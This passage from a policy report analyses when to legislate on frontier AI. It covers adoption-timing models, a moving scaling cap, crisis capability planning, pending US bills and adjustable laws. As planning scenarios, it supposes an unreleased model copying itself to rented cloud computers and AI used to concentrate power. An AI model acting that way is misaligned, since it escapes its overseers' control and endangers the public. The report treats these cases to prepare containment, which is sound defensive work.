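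In the earlier model with an easy and a hard case, there is a 70 per cent chance that AI systems will not cross the threshold within 18 months. Passing the law today is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 50 − 0.4 × 30 = 9. If legislators wait a year, the chance that the law is in time drops to 58 per cent. Waiting is still better if the year's evidence cuts the chance of a bad design from 40 per cent to below about 34 per cent. So Rinehart can be right even when early arrival is fairly likely, provided that legislators learn from that evidence.

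The government can also avoid most of the harm from waiting. If it spends the year of waiting hiring testers and drafting the detailed rules, the law might take effect six months after it passes instead of 18. It would then take effect on the same date as a law passed today, so any improvement in its design would come without added delay. Governments should therefore first build whatever would otherwise hold up the law.

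Sarma and colleagues suggest that policies for workers can wait until job losses appear, while safety and security measures should be tied to what AI systems can do. They also propose two signs that planners should stop assuming that key capabilities are far off: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that does more than half of AI research.

### How fast should society adopt a risky technology?

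Economists have studied a related question, which is how quickly to adopt a technology whose harms are still unknown. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Their numerical example makes these assumptions:

- There is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology has seriously harmful uses. If it has, they come to light after 20 years on average.
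- The harm in a sector would be between one and five times what the sector produces.
- Half of the sectors using the technology at that point could not switch back.

Each year without harm lowers the probability of future harm, from 20 per cent at the start to 8 per cent after 20 years. Society should therefore adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 per cent.

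A better technology should spread more slowly, because the possible harm grows with its abilities and, when growth is fast, a short delay gives up little of the long-run benefit. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. A government can tax each sector's use of the technology, or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let companies in the other sectors decide for themselves.

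The schedules are long partly because the new technology in the model starts out no better than the old one. Under the model's equation, no sector should adopt it for about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. AI is already useful, so these dates are a poor guide to AI adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about harms by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers what changes if people learn only by using the technology. The model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period if everyone uses it, but also does damage of 30 if it turns out to be harmful. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Without discounting, the best first-period adoption levels are as follows.

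| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | Use reveals harm, and society can withdraw AI | Use reveals harm, but society can't withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 35 per cent, full adoption loses 0.5 on average in the first period, but society learns whether to continue, and that knowledge is worth 6.5 in the second. When society can't withdraw AI, the chance to learn makes a hopeful planner more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one bolder.

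If laboratory tests can reveal AI's harms, nobody needs to release it to learn about them. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes that a pause is justified by what can be learned during it. A government with its own testers can therefore justify a pause more easily than one without. Gans warns, though, that laboratory tests may miss effects that depend on how people respond, such as students losing motivation when AI can do their assignments.

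### A speed limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society does if the technology is good or suffers less if the technology is bad.

At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows by then, and sets the cap at that level. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes without penalty. For example, a regulator might let companies double their training compute this half-year and decide about the next doubling after seeing how the new models behave.

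Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee, however the company learns and whatever its preferences are within the model. The company may know no more than the regulator, and in that case no policy can beat the regulator's own choice, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that choice. If the company stops short of the cap, it must see some reason for caution, and that reason is also good enough for society, which is less eager to scale up than the company is.

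They also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the moving cap is the only policy offering this guarantee which the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The cap works the same way if the extra time also lets people find ways to reduce the harm. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

Enforcement depends on what a regulator can observe. Gan points out that to enforce a pause on AI development, a regulator has to know that no chips are training or improving models. To enforce a ceiling on risk, it needs outside assessors who can estimate the danger itself, which is much harder.

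### What survives a sudden jump?

Years of safe experience with a weak system may be little guide to how safe a much stronger one is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's slower case, the best level of adoption for the new technology at year 20 is about 3 per cent of sectors. If its quality then unexpectedly doubled, their equation would raise that level to 85 per cent, because the benefits and possible harms would both double while the chance of harm stayed at 8 per cent.

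A cautious planner might treat the improved technology as unfamiliar and reset the estimated chance of harm to 20 per cent. The best adoption level is then 31 per cent, or 3 per cent if the possible harm also doubles relative to what each sector produces. The adoption schedule therefore has to change after a jump in capability, but the advice to admit the most dangerous uses last holds in all three cases.

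Gans's case for learning by use weakens as the potential damage grows. In the example where society can withdraw AI, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 50 per cent. If the damage is ten times larger, the limit drops to about 6.5 per cent. The argument fails if society can't recover from the first harm.

The case for a speed limit is the strongest, because the proof allows information to arrive in almost any pattern, including late news that changes the meaning of earlier results. But the proof assumes that the company controls the level of ability and that the regulator can see it. A company can choose how much computing power to use in training but can't be sure what abilities will result, so a cap on computing power could fail to prevent a sudden jump in ability. Smaller increases with tests in between would reduce that risk but not remove it.

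### Which responses do most crises need?

Governments can plan who would deal with the next crisis even if they can't predict what it will be. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can work out today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power they would need to cut the model off.

Their method, capability-based planning, starts from four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each, the planner picks three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and writes a scenario for each of the eight combinations. The planner then rates every government capability in every scenario on whether it is needed, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how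 much it would help and what harm it might do. The capabilities that recur across scenarios are the ones to build first.

The full list has 65 entries, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed system. The main types fall into three groups:

- **Before a failure:** detecting danger, monitoring, verifying what companies report, and making deployed systems harder to attack.
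- **After a failure:** containing the system, repairing the damage and restoring services.
- **In most scenarios:** mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries.

Planning for existential crises as well as lesser catastrophes added only containment powers, over computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

Nearly all of the 13 capabilities in the pilot needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62 per cent, and concentration of power, at 57 per cent. It was smaller for biological threats, at 38 per cent, and cyberattacks, at 36 per cent, because existing agencies could do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had built 11 might still fail. The pilot had so few raters that these figures are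 only illustrative, but they support the reply to Rinehart about lead time.

Mengesha and colleagues also could not identify a British body responsible for working out what AI crises require across departments. The country's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which suits a threat with a known date better than one that may come suddenly.

For little money, a government can name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check its working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators before it needs them. Other remedies are harder to time, because the method identifies what a government should have in place but not when to pay for it. The method's scenarios also fit rapid progress better than a slowdown, so planners should add some in which AI improves little and budgets shrink.

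### What is on the table in late 2026?

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws. The table compares the proposals with the voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies and with Britain's approach.

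| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | If key capabilities arrive early | If they stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Proposed | The government could block a model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Light rules keep the cost of acting early low |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Developers would need approval before releasing a model | Licensing could burden companies for years with little benefit |
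| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most measures would take 18 months | Evaluators would have time to gain experience, and growth limits could stay unused |
| White House accord | Agreed, voluntary | External auditors start soon, but companies can withdraw | Easy to drop or revise |
| British approach | Seeking international principles, no bill yet | No new legal powers | Time to reach agreement and write a better-informed law |

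The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. It would also come closest of the three to an adaptive speed limit, by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast capabilities grow or how much companies put into developing them.

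Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the draft's biggest problem. If the Act passed in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028. METR's time horizons would grow 32-fold during those 18 months at the current doubling time. On Lifland and colleagues' forecast, AI better than top experts could well arrive before 2028, roughly a year or more before most of the Act took effect.

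The emergency power covers part of that gap, but officials need good evidence before they halt a model, and the evaluators who would supply it might not be in place. Shortening the delay alone could leave the office without enough staff. It would be better to expand the center's staff now, before any bill passes, since carrying out the bills would take similar skills and the center's budget is already too small for its present duties.

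None of the three is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the same week that President Trump still opposed regulation. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could still veto a bill.

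The proposals have changed quickly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June plan to override state AI laws for three years. The original FRONTIER Act followed in July and aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws alone. If Congress had passed a permanent override in June, it would now be hard to undo, which is some evidence for Rinehart's point about waiting.

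AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws can help in either outcome, because reports build up evidence during a stall and may give some warning before an early arrival. But such requirements depend on someone in government being able to trace the cause of an incident and contain it, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Reports may achieve little if the office that receives them has no technical staff.

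The White House accord is the fastest of the measures. The six companies have until 31 December to hire external auditors, and Reuters reports that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A voluntary agreement can move this quickly partly because it gives the government no new power over a company that leaves. That makes the accord a weak substitute for rules, but it is a good first step if officials use the auditors' findings to write them later.

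Britain has put international agreement first. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. Business Quarter reports that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Common principles could ease the fear that legislating will hand rivals the lead. But negotiations may take years, and Britain could draft legal powers in the meantime. Its AI Security Institute already has the technical staff, so Britain mainly lacks the law.

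### Laws that can change

Legislators can write laws that are easier to adjust. An enabling power lets an agency act later without a new law. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. A review clause requires them to reconsider the law but keeps it in force meanwhile.

Suppose a law does 10 units of good a year if it suits the technology and 10 units of harm a year if it doesn't. There is a 60 per cent chance that it does, and after three years everyone will know. A sunset clause would then end the law unless legislators renewed it, while a review clause would keep it unless they repealed it. If legislators always act on what they have learned, the law is worth an average of 6 units a year from then on with either clause, compared with 2 if nobody can change it. If they deadlock half the time, it is worth 3 with a sunset clause, because half of the good laws lapse,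 and 4 with a review clause, because half of the bad ones survive. With the same rate of deadlock but a 40 per cent chance that the law suits the technology, it would be worth 2 with a sunset clause and 1 with a review clause.

Legislators who expect deadlock should therefore choose a review clause for a law they think is probably right and a sunset clause for one they doubt. A three-year sunset clause in a law passed in mid-2027 would force a vote in mid-2030, possibly just as AI systems were crossing the threshold. Congress could let costly duties expire but keep the testing staff and the right to inspect models.

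*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends more frequent reviews, every three or six months, and controls that tighten automatically when officials see certain capabilities or incidents, so that the rules stay usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. Legislatures can't rewrite laws every quarter, so they would have to leave the details to an agency. Xavier's framework synthesizes earlier work, and nobody has tested it.

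Officials could misuse enabling powers. A government that can halt any model could threaten a company for political reasons, or halt its rivals' models and keep the most capable system for itself. The concentration of power is one of the four crises that Mengesha and colleagues plan for, so emergency powers could help cause a crisis as well as end one. Congress could reduce the danger by making each halt order expire within weeks unless a court extends it, and by requiring the agency to publish its reasons. These limits would slow an honest government slightly, but they are worth having because several later administrations could hold the power if capabilities stall.

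Unused powers can also decay. If a testing team loses a fifth of its staff each year and replaces nobody, about a third remain after five years. Plans go out of date as well. In the 2000s, the United States built its list of emergency capabilities using 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and those scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

Standing staff keep their skills better if they have regular work. During a stall, AI evaluators can test current models, which also helps with present risks. Officials need to practise using emergency powers, or they may discover during a crisis that nobody knows whom to call. In 2026 Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the results. A similar exercise for AI could start with the self-copying model and measure how many hours officials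 take to find the right cloud provider and shut the model down.
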